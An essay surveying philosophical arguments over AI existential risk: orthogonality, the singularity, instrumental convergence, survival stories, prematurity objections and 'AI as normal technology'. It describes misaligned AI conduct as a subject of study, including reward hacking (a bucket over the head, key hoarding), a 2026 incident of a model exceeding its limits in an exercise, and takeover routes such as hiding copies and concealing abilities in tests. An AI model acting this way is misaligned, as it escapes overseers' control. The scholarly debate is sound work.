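An argument fails if a word changes its meaning halfway through. Feathers are light and nothing light is dark, but it does not follow that no feather is dark. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the standard argument for AI risk makes this mistake with "intelligence". They reconstruct it as follows:

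1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They argue that premise 1 is about general intelligence, which includes all human mental abilities and more, while premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. Each premise is true for the kind of intelligence it describes. But people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so an AI that surpasses humans in every mental ability should be able to do the same.

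Müller and Cannon use the example of an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. People who fear AI suppose it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. A program that thinks about its off switch is already reasoning about more than the game, and Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also reason about ethics.

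Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, answered within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program could certainly consider the thought that some things matter more than Go, but it might not accept it, since greater intelligence also helps a system reject claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "matters" means "helps to win at Go", the program would judge the thought false.

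Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. A machine that wants paperclips and wonders whether to care about ecosystems instead needs a standard for comparing the two goals. Its standard is the number of paperclips, so it should nearly always keep its present goal. He allows exceptions. For example, a stronger AI might capture the machine and offer to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees to care about ecosystems. The machine would then rewrite its goal for the sake of paperclips.

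This answers the charge that the argument changes the meaning of a word. Looking beyond the board for a better way to win is different from asking whether winning is worthwhile, and a system could be very good at the first without the second affecting what it does. Müller and Cannon could still be right if there are objective moral truths that motivate anyone who understands them, a possibility that Häggström discusses separately. They point out that defenders of the argument have to deny either that such truths exist or that a superintelligence would act on them, and should give reasons.

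A moral AI might still be unsafe. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they do not endorse this view. D'Alessandro has argued in *Philosophical Studies* that an AI that follows standard rule-based moral theories need not be especially safe. In the same journal, Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that if AI with human-like intelligence must share the human ability to change one's deepest values, engineers who give it good values cannot guarantee that it will keep them.

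*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people treat the orthogonality thesis as evidence that hostile AI is likely, although the thesis is only about what is possible. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, Cannon had meanwhile summarised his own paper for the other side of the debate, the readers of LessWrong, and asked them to find mistakes.

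### Whether intelligence could keep growing

The second argument in the survey by Bales and his co-authors depends on machine intelligence growing at an increasing rate for a long time. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but sees little reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

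Curves like this have misled people before. A famous 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth has slowed.

Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of computer chip research fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years because companies spent far more on research.

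An intelligence explosion could still happen even if ideas get harder to find, because machines that do research would add to the research effort as they improved. Suppose that each doubling of their intelligence also doubles the research they do in a year, and that the first doubling takes one year. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, each takes three quarters as long as the last, and any number of doublings fit into four years. If every doubling needs three times as much research, each takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes 38 years.

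By this standard, Thorstad's figures for chips are less discouraging than they look. Research productivity fell 18-fold over those 43 years, but chip capacity doubled about 21 times, so each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more research than the last. However, doubling a chip's capacity does not double the intelligence of the system that runs on it, and chips also face physical limits. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic shows that the feedback exists, but does not show that it could continue while intelligence grows a thousandfold.

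Thorstad is right that a claim as extreme as an intelligence explosion needs much better evidence than anyone has. His criticism matters most for Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a system to far surpass people before they can respond. It does little to weaken Carlsmith's argument, which requires AI that surpasses people at some important tasks but not an intelligence explosion.

### From wanting power to taking over the world

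Carlsmith's third and fourth premises both depend on instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people use this name for three claims of very different strength:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

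The first claim is easy to accept, but the case for existential risk depends on the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument that AI would take over therefore has to show that it would care too little about anything a takeover would destroy to be deterred.

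Several researchers have tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known theorem, which the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, starts from the idea that an agent has more power when it has more options. In a simplified case, a machine can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If its designers assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states at random, each state is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the better choice in three quarters of the possible assignments. Turner and colleagues conjectured that, for similar reasons, the best strategies usually involve gathering resources at the expense of other agents.

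Thorstad replies with an example he calls Dreamland. The designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the machine counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network contains 97 states and staying on still leads to three, 97 per cent of random assignments of value favour Dreamland. If counting states predicts what machines will do, this is an easy way to make them safe. The natural objection is that an intelligent machine would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but in that case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will choose, and the original argument that machines will avoid shutdown loses much of its force.

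In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher who works on decision theory, studied the same question without assuming that the machine's goals are good. He supposed that an agent's desires are random and asked which choices rationality alone would favour. He found that such an agent tends to leave less to chance, keep its present desires and keep its options open. He did not find a general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself, two other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that the tendencies he did find support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

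Other philosophers have attacked the assumptions behind the thesis. Nathaniel Sharadin argues that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the main philosophical accounts do not lead to the frightening conclusion. Bales argues that a common argument for thinking that advanced AI would maximise expected utility does not establish its conclusion. According to that argument, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, only poorer, so a machine that avoids such traps should act as if it were maximising something.

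These criticisms defeat any attempt to derive catastrophe from rationality alone. They are weaker against Carlsmith, who did not think every capable system would seek power and gave his third premise a probability of only 40 per cent. Thorstad notes in his last objection that most ways of shuffling his values would make him want to rob an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but that his upbringing made him unlikely to end up with such values. The argument must therefore turn to the goals a machine's training tends to produce, which theorems about random goals cannot reveal.

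### Evidence from systems that already misbehave

In a 2023 paper in *Synthese*, the German philosopher Leonard Dung argued that existing language models and game-playing programs are already sometimes misaligned. He found that these faults can be hard to predict, detect and correct, and that they occur in systems with different designs and training methods. He concluded that misalignment is the default result of machine learning, and he expected it to become more harmful and harder to fix as systems become more capable.

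Thorstad discusses several cases in which training went wrong. Researchers rewarded one program for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another had to open chests with keys, but learned to value the keys themselves and kept collecting them even when it had plenty. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen but denies that they support a prediction of catastrophe. A system that wanted people to drink slightly too much green tea would also be misaligned, but not catastrophically. He also thinks the programs went wrong partly because they were so simple. When he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

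His experiment shows that the model can identify what people would object to, but it is much weaker evidence of how a system would act during a long task. A misaligned system that understood the question might well give the same answer. The incidents of 2026 also involved sophisticated systems. Claude Mythos 5 could surely have explained why attacking real organisations during an exercise was wrong, but still took actions that affected some of them. Those incidents support Dung's claim that misalignment persists in capable systems. They do not show an AI trying to gain lasting power over people, so the step from Carlsmith's fourth premise to his fifth remains a matter of judgement.

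Carlsmith thought his sixth premise was almost certain, and few critics have spent much time on it. Bales is an exception. According to Thorstad, Bales distinguishes three senses in which humanity could lose power and argues that many such losses would fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Most people already have almost no influence over world affairs, and their lives can still go well.

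### Four ways to survive

Critics of Carlsmith can stop once they have found a doubtful premise. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask optimists to do more and explain how humanity would survive. They think there are four main possibilities:

- Technical plateau: science never finds a way to build extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
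- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy humanity.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, a common analogy in accident prevention. Every slice has holes, and a disaster happens only if the holes line up.

Each story about how humanity survives advanced AI faces a difficulty. Rapid progress and heavy investment make a technical plateau less likely, and AI might not need to be superintelligent to threaten humanity. A ban would need agreement among countries and companies that each want the benefits of AI. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources and the conflict that people create by trying to control the machines. Oversight depends on people, regulations and off switches, all of which sometimes fail.

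Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne calculate the risk by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the risk is 1 in 10,000, and if each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent. They think the 1 in 10,000 figure requires too much confidence. For example, if the two plateaus together have an even chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight must together have a 90 per cent chance of working to keep the risk down to 5 per cent.

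The calculation goes wrong if people judge each layer separately when one cause could defeat several. Suppose the world is equally likely to be cautious, with each layer failing 20 per cent of the time, or reckless, with each failing 80 per cent of the time. Each layer still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is (0.2⁴ + 0.8⁴) ÷ 2, or about 21 per cent, more than three times the original figure. A race between companies could easily have this effect, since it would make a ban harder and leave less time for alignment and oversight. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne acknowledge some overlap between the last two layers, because machines in conflict with people would also be harder to supervise.

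Their figures are not comparable with Carlsmith's, because theirs cover the next few thousand years and his stop at 2070. Even a small risk adds up over such a long period, and a risk of 0.1 per cent a year leaves only a 5 per cent chance of surviving 3,000 years. This is a large part of their case against oversight, but the same reasoning would make almost any constant danger fatal. If the annual risk began at 0.1 per cent and fell by 1 per cent of its value each year, the total risk would never exceed about 10 per cent. They answer that new abilities will keep creating dangers that existing safety methods do not cover, and that developers will respond to any success in safety by building something more powerful. This is plausible for the next few decades, but much less clearly so for thousands of years.

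### Whether safety research could backfire

The four stories also suggest, uncomfortably, that preventing an accident that would destroy a city could leave humanity worse off later, if the accident would have led to a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that people who hope for a ban should prepare to use accidents and near misses to get one, though they do not recommend letting accidents happen.

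Several papers develop this worry. Cappelen, Josh Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety work does more harm than good under three assumptions: AI will certainly fail at some point, more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. The argument depends heavily on failure being certain, because if safety work has a good enough chance of preventing failure altogether, it can be worthwhile even though the failures that remain are worse.

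Another exchange began when Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents, systems that use a language model to plan in ordinary words, make catastrophe less likely because people can give them goals the same way. Inchul Yum replied in 2024 that systems that easily adopt their users' goals would also suit terrorists and rogue states. Kirk-Giannini answered in the same journal that this does not show that alignment research is harmful overall.

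### Catastrophe by accumulation

All the arguments so far concern AI systems that gain the power to defeat humanity. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual picture "decisive" because it involves an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over a long period until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

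In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2035, fake videos make it almost impossible to tell what is true, and criminals break into household devices. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people stop saying what they think. Trust in the media and public institutions declines, while automated trading makes markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. A healthy society might have coped with any one of these problems, including the attack, but this one has lost much of its ability to respond.

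Accumulative risk does not depend on orthogonality, instrumental convergence or an intelligence explosion, so the criticisms by Müller, Cannon and Thorstad do not apply to it. It also differs from Christiano's scenario of gradual loss of control, in which AI systems acquire the influence that people lose. In Kasirzadeh's version, ordinary criminals, governments and companies can do most of the damage using AI.

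In 2023 Hinton said that his worries were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, whose concerns he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who studies surveillance or disinformation may be working on existential risk without believing in superintelligence, and someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to support that work. The two groups still need not agree about why the work matters, since a bank that uses biased software to refuse a loan has wronged the applicant whether or not this contributes to a global collapse.

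The hardest claim to establish is that the collapse would be permanent. Societies have recovered from wars, epidemics and the fall of governments, and long blackouts in a distrustful world could kill enormous numbers of people without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh's comparison with climate change shows that small harms can add up to a large one. To be existential, the harm must also prevent survivors from rebuilding. There is less reason to expect that in the 2035 example than in Bostrom's scenario, where the superintelligence would still be there to stop them.

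### Why analytic philosophers took it up

The subject suits analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking departments, which values explicit premises and precise definitions. A graduate student can write a paper on one of Carlsmith's premises without building an AI system. The argument also gives a practical use to old questions, such as whether moral beliefs motivate people and whether rational agents must maximise utility.

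Some philosophers have worked on how to build a machine that lets people switch it off. Elliott Thornley proposes training AI to have no preference between being shut down earlier and being shut down later. Philosophers had long discussed such gaps in preferences. Someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, and adding £100 to the lawyer's salary would not settle it. A machine with the right gaps would have no reason to accept even a small loss to stop anyone pressing its shutdown button. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, so that people could get it to work by offering shutdown as the reward.

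The most important parts of the argument are not always the easiest for philosophers to analyse. Bales concedes in the abstract of his takeover paper that philosophers are often poorly equipped to answer empirical questions about future AI. Premises 3 to 5 in Carlsmith's list depend heavily on the answers to such questions.

Philosophers from other traditions object to the argument's assumptions. Hubert Dreyfus, drawing on Martin Heidegger, argued from the 1960s that human intelligence depends on having a body, practical skills and a shared way of life, none of which people can fully write down as rules. His criticism was sound against programs made of explicit rules, but neural networks learn skills that nobody has written down, and machines without human bodies now solve major problems in mathematics. His criticism is stronger against the idea that a machine could care about anything.

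Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that people long used supposed differences in intelligence to justify ruling over others, and that this history makes it seem natural to expect a more intelligent machine to dominate. Shannon Vallor, who works on virtue ethics and technology at Edinburgh, argues in *The AI Mirror* (2024) that AI reflects humanity's past behaviour. She worries most that people will come to see themselves as inferior machines and lose confidence in their ability to choose a different future.

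Carlsmith could accept most of this and keep his argument, because he says very little in it depends on the word "intelligence". A system that plans well enough to take control would be dangerous whatever anyone called its abilities. Cave's and Vallor's objections are more damaging to the wider idea of existential risk, which depends on some view of humanity's potential. Carlsmith's sixth premise is that losing power to machines would destroy most of that potential, but he devoted only a short section to it and wrote that he had not thought about its probability very much.

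## The objection that the concern is premature

Someone could accept all six of Carlsmith's premises and still think nobody needs to work on the problem yet. People who call the concern premature may mean that dangerous AI is far off, that researchers know too little about it to do useful work now, or that there will be warning signs and enough time to act on them. A person can hold any one of these views without the others, since the danger could be close but too poorly understood to study, or a century away but likely to arrive without warning.

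### Overpopulation on Mars

In March 2015 Andrew Ng told a conference run by the chipmaker Nvidia that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu and had helped to start Google's deep learning team. His comparison became the best-known form of the objection, perhaps because it combines all three claims. Nobody has set foot on Mars, so the problem is distant. Nobody knows what a city there would need, so it is too early to plan for one. A settlement would also take generations to fill up, so its residents would have time to notice the problem.

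Stuart Russell thought a better comparison than Ng's overpopulation on Mars was a plan to move the human race there without considering what people would breathe. DeepMind and others were already trying to build general AI in 2015, whereas nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars. Ng's comparison also assumes that AI would advance slowly, as populations grow, which was one of the main points in dispute. Bostrom expected a fast takeoff.

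Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, gave more detailed reasons for doubt in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, an October 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review. He listed mistakes that people make when they forecast AI, such as extending an exponential curve too far. An iPod costing about $400 held 10 gigabytes in 2002 and 160 in 2007. If its memory had then doubled every year, a $400 device would have held about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best iPhone of that year cost far more and held 256. Exponential growth stops, he argued, when it reaches a physical limit or when nobody will pay for more.

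Another mistake is to treat a future technology as magic, which Brooks thought people do when they describe future AI as having no limits. Isaac Newton could not have guessed an iPhone's limits, such as its need for frequent charging. A third mistake is to infer general competence from performance on one task. In 2017 a program could caption a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park" but could not answer what shape a Frisbee is or whether people can eat one.

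Free chatbots now answer both Frisbee questions, so that example is out of date. The mistake is still easy to make, for instance by assuming that a model able to prove theorems could also run a company. Brooks's point about exponentials also still applies, although companies have a much stronger reason to pay for more capable AI than customers had to pay for an iPod with enormous storage. But a list of common mistakes does not show that any particular forecast is wrong, and forecasters can also err by expecting too little.

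The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of inflated claims about AI, still argues that extinction is not close. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus 2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, who had told the broadcaster that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus told readers not to worry about that scenario, though he defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought some of his claims were true. Marcus denied only that AI will kill everyone by 2030, whereas Ng in 2015 had placed killer robots in the far future. Marcus could easily be right about 2030, but that would not be a reason to postpone work on the risks.

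### A survey of senior AI researchers

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed leading AI researchers to find out whether they expected superintelligence soon. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent his anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for lasting contributions to the field. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Eighty fellows, or 41 per cent, replied.

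| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon for over 92 per cent of respondents. One fellow had commented that it would most likely take centuries. MIT Technology Review published Etzioni's article in September 2016 under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

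In the same magazine that November, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, pointed out that the survey had not asked whether superintelligence would be a threat. They also objected to treating "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell, one of the fellows, had chosen that answer himself, so the 92.5 per cent included at least one of the best-known people warning about the risk. Bostrom's view would also fit that answer, since he had written that other experts put too little weight on late dates. Dafoe and Russell explained that the warning had never depended on superintelligence being imminent.

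The question also didn't record how uncertain each fellow was. Someone who gave superintelligence a 40 per cent chance of arriving within 25 years, and a 60 per cent chance of arriving later, would still tick "more than 25 years". A 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers included a direct question about priorities, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026).

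The fellows were right about the first ten years, because no system met Bostrom's definition by March 2026. The next period runs until 2041, and forecasts made in 2026 still differ by decades, so the majority of the fellows could turn out to be right. But even the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which expects a long wait, imply roughly a one in five chance of AGI by 2039. That is hard to reconcile with calling AGI a problem for the far future. Progress in AI has weakened this version of the objection more than the other two.

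### Research on machines that do not exist yet

Even if Ng was wrong about how far off the problem was, he could still have been right that nobody could do much about it in 2015. Engineers mostly learn to make machines safe by studying the ones they have. Flying became safer because investigators examined crashes and manufacturers then changed their designs. In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared urgent work on controlling superintelligence to trying in 1925 to work out how to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers in 1925 could have tested ideas about jet safety only on propeller planes.

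In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues similarly argued that planning around long-range forecasts is impractical because the unknowns grow exponentially as people forecast further ahead. They thought that predicting how a superintelligence might manipulate people could be interesting but would not give regulators anything concrete to do. They did not want all research on extinction to stop, and they expected some of it, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour, to be useful straight away.

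The usual reply is that some problems take a long time to solve. Russell argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would say it was too soon to start work. Richards and colleagues also used asteroids, but to argue that society is right to spend little on unlikely disasters. People have done some work on deflecting asteroids early. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it as a test, although the asteroid was no danger to anyone.

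An example shows how much depends on the length of the work. Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes 20 years of research, and that hiring more people can't shorten this. Suppose also that research in the next ten years goes at only a fifth of the normal speed, because researchers don't yet have the right kind of system to study. Those ten years would then achieve as much as two normal years, leaving 18 years of work at normal speed. The table gives the chance that dangerous AI arrives before the research is finished, under two views of when it will arrive.

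| | Long timelines: the chance rises by 1 percentage point a year | Short timelines: 50% within 10 years, 70% within 20, 80% within 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Start now at full speed, finish in year 20 | 20% | 70% |
| Start now but work slowly at first, finish in year 28 | 28% | about 78% |
| Wait ten years, finish in year 30 | 30% | 80% |

If early research is as productive as later research, waiting ten years to start adds 10 percentage points to the risk of being too late. If early research is mostly wasted, waiting adds only 2. So if LeCun is right, starting early may lose most of its benefit, but the small benefit left may still be worth having when the research costs little. If advanced AI is coming soon, even starting at once leaves a 70 per cent chance of being too late. Delaying AI by five years would lower that risk to about 60 per cent, as large a gain as starting research now instead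 of in ten years. People who expect advanced AI soon therefore have a reason to ask for slower development as well as more research.

The record of early research gives the objection some support. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. A version of this method later helped train ChatGPT, so research on a simple system carried over to a much more capable one. MIRI, which had worked mainly from theory, announced in 2020 that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Amodei's comparison of the models of 2023 with bacteria also supports the objection. But the backflip method also worked against anyone who wanted more time, because it helped turn language models into a product that millions of people wanted.

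By 2026 researchers had capable agents to study, and some of those agents had broken the limits people set for them. The lack of a concrete system is therefore no longer a reason to delay safety research. The objection still applies to systems far more advanced than today's, since methods that work on current models may fail on them. But if companies could build such systems soon, the possibility that these methods will fail is a reason to build them more slowly.

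### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

The claim that there will be time to react does not depend on AI being distant or mysterious. Brooks argued in his 2017 essay that superintelligence would not take the world by surprise, because less intelligent and less hostile machines would exist long before any that wanted to get rid of people. In 2020 Etzioni proposed warning signs, which he called canaries in the coal mines of AI, including programs that formulate their own learning problems, cars that drive themselves as well as people do, and AI doctors. He expected that if one of these signs appeared, people would still have ample time to design reliable off switches before AI reached the human level. Whether he was right depends on how long AI at that level takes to arrive and how long the switches take to design, which the table compares.

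Richards and colleagues gave the most detailed version of the argument. They identified three ways one species drives another extinct: competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing its environment. They then asked what would have to happen before AI could do each of these.

- AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks. It could do without them only if machines ran the whole economy, from mining and shipping to chip factories.
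- AI cannot hunt people, but it could kill large numbers of them if it controlled weapons of mass destruction. Governments would first have to build such weapons and hand them over.
- AI could damage the climate by using too much energy, but people decide how many data centres to build.

At each of these steps, people can see the danger growing and stop. Richards and colleagues argued that until the economy was fully automated, a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity, because it would need people as much as people need the plants that produce oxygen. They expected full automation to take a long time, since robots were improving much more slowly than software. They thought the best defence against an AI that tried to trick people into building what it needed would be the training and tools that already protect people from fraud.

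One of their own examples, the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period, is less reassuring. They use it to show that intelligence does not decide which species survive. The plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three quarters of all species, without competing with or hunting most of the animals that died. If a process with no intelligence can do this, people cannot assume they are safe from a machine just because it depends on them, since it might not understand what it was destroying.

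The dependence argument also covers only extinction. A superintelligence that needed people to run power stations for another thirty years would have a reason to keep enough of them alive, but not to leave them in charge. If people could never regain control, that would still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, and they would lose their remaining protection once the power stations were automated.

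Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the checkpoints argument as a series of premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They wanted to give critics a more rigorous hearing than newspapers had, although one of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. In their version, a superintelligence can threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, and people can intervene at each one, so people can prevent the threat. They list five checkpoints: building the superintelligence, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the economy, giving it access to terrible weapons, and failing to switch it off.

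Swoboda and colleagues find the last four unconvincing because they come after the superintelligence exists. By definition, it would be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could earn money in financial markets, shape public opinion, and hack into weapons systems it had not been given access to. As for the off switch, they quote Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, who asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. They reply that the machine would expect this and could hide copies of itself elsewhere, or make itself so important to power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage.

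This reply comes close to what Brooks called magic, because it assumes the machine would have whatever ability it needed to get past each checkpoint. A system good at trading could make money and pay people to work for it. But it would still need those people, and a copy of a very large model needs a data centre full of specialised chips to run, which is harder to hide than a file. The reply shows that the later checkpoints might fail, which makes relying on them a poor plan, but it doesn't show that they would fail.

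The decision whether to build a superintelligence is a more promising checkpoint. Steven Pinker's advice on an all-powerful Doomsday Computer, in a book that Swoboda and colleagues quote, was "don't build one". This works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then agree to stop, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and tools for looking inside them can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Competition gives each company a reason to play down the danger, and no laboratory joined the pause that thousands of people requested in 2023.

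Richards and colleagues also hoped that dealing with probable harms would prevent the improbable one. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a similar idea, which they call the argument from human frailty. If AI can only become catastrophic through human carelessness, greed or malice, then people can reduce the danger by tackling those faults, without studying superintelligence. But people need to know which faults matter most, and to find out they have to study how a catastrophe might happen. For example, a regulator who has never considered whether a model might hide its abilities during a test would not know that careless testing is one of the faults to fix.

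Events since 2023 support the first half of the checkpoints argument. Brooks was right that weaker machines would come first, and some of them have misbehaved in tests where people could see it. The second half, that people would then stop, looks less well supported. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow down automated AI research. They had seen a warning sign but could not yet do much about it, because the necessary tools and rules did not exist.

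### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a different reason to expect time to react. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, rejects the habit of treating AI like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent, which they find in both utopian and dystopian predictions. They do not claim that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

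Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished stages that forecasters often treat as one: researchers find new methods, companies turn the methods into products, people start to use the products, and organisations change how they work to get the full benefit. The last stages are slow, especially where mistakes can kill people. Factory owners needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. A program for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. They therefore expected AI to transform the economy over decades, however quickly new models came out.

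Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar reason for doubting that AI will take over. A system needs power as well as intelligence to do great harm, they argue, and companies and governments would not give it power over important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones. Bostrom's treacherous turn is meant to show that good behaviour in small matters proves little, but Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can study with tests and monitoring. They also distrust plans to restrict advanced AI to a few trusted companies, since this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a handful of systems. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

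The essay was so influential that Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter after it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also warned that readers won over by OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 might have misunderstood the thesis. It concerns how AI affects the world, so a model's capability neither confirms nor refutes it. For the same reason, computer-checked solutions to famous mathematical problems are not evidence against it.

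They also wrote in the guide that it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, in which machines overtake human researchers within a few years. But in November 2025 they and the team behind *AI 2027* published a joint essay in the magazine Asterisk about where they agreed. Both groups thought that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also agreed that if companies built and deployed a strong enough form of AGI in the near future, it would not be a normal technology.

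Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, kept the thesis but stated this condition prominently. In July, he told a large machine-learning conference in Seoul that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, such as AI beginning to improve itself recursively. He thought people should take that possibility seriously, but he denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

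Some critics think the condition will not hold for long. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) reduces the dispute to whether AI can learn to do everything people do. theahura sees no reason why it could not, since a company can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train the next model on the recordings. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that some jobs are permanently safe, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is about speed. Recording and training for thousands of occupations would take time, and employers would still have to reorganise around the result.

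AI companies are the more serious exception. A hospital may need years to adopt a new tool, but the engineers who build a model can use it in their own research the same day, without waiting for regulatory approval or new facilities. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic concerns this kind of use. If the danger comes from a system that improves AI research inside the company that made it, slow adoption elsewhere protects people less than Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggest. Their argument is still strong for dangers that come from AI running hospitals, armies and power grids, and AI's small effects on GDP and employment so far are what they would expect.

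### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker had doubted the danger since at least 2014, when he accused AI pessimists of projecting male ambition onto machines. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had co-written *AI 2027*, challenged him on X to a public debate. Six days later Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, because he thought formal debates reward clever retorts and turn complex issues into a choice between two sides. He apologised for any offence but stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios were "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip machine.

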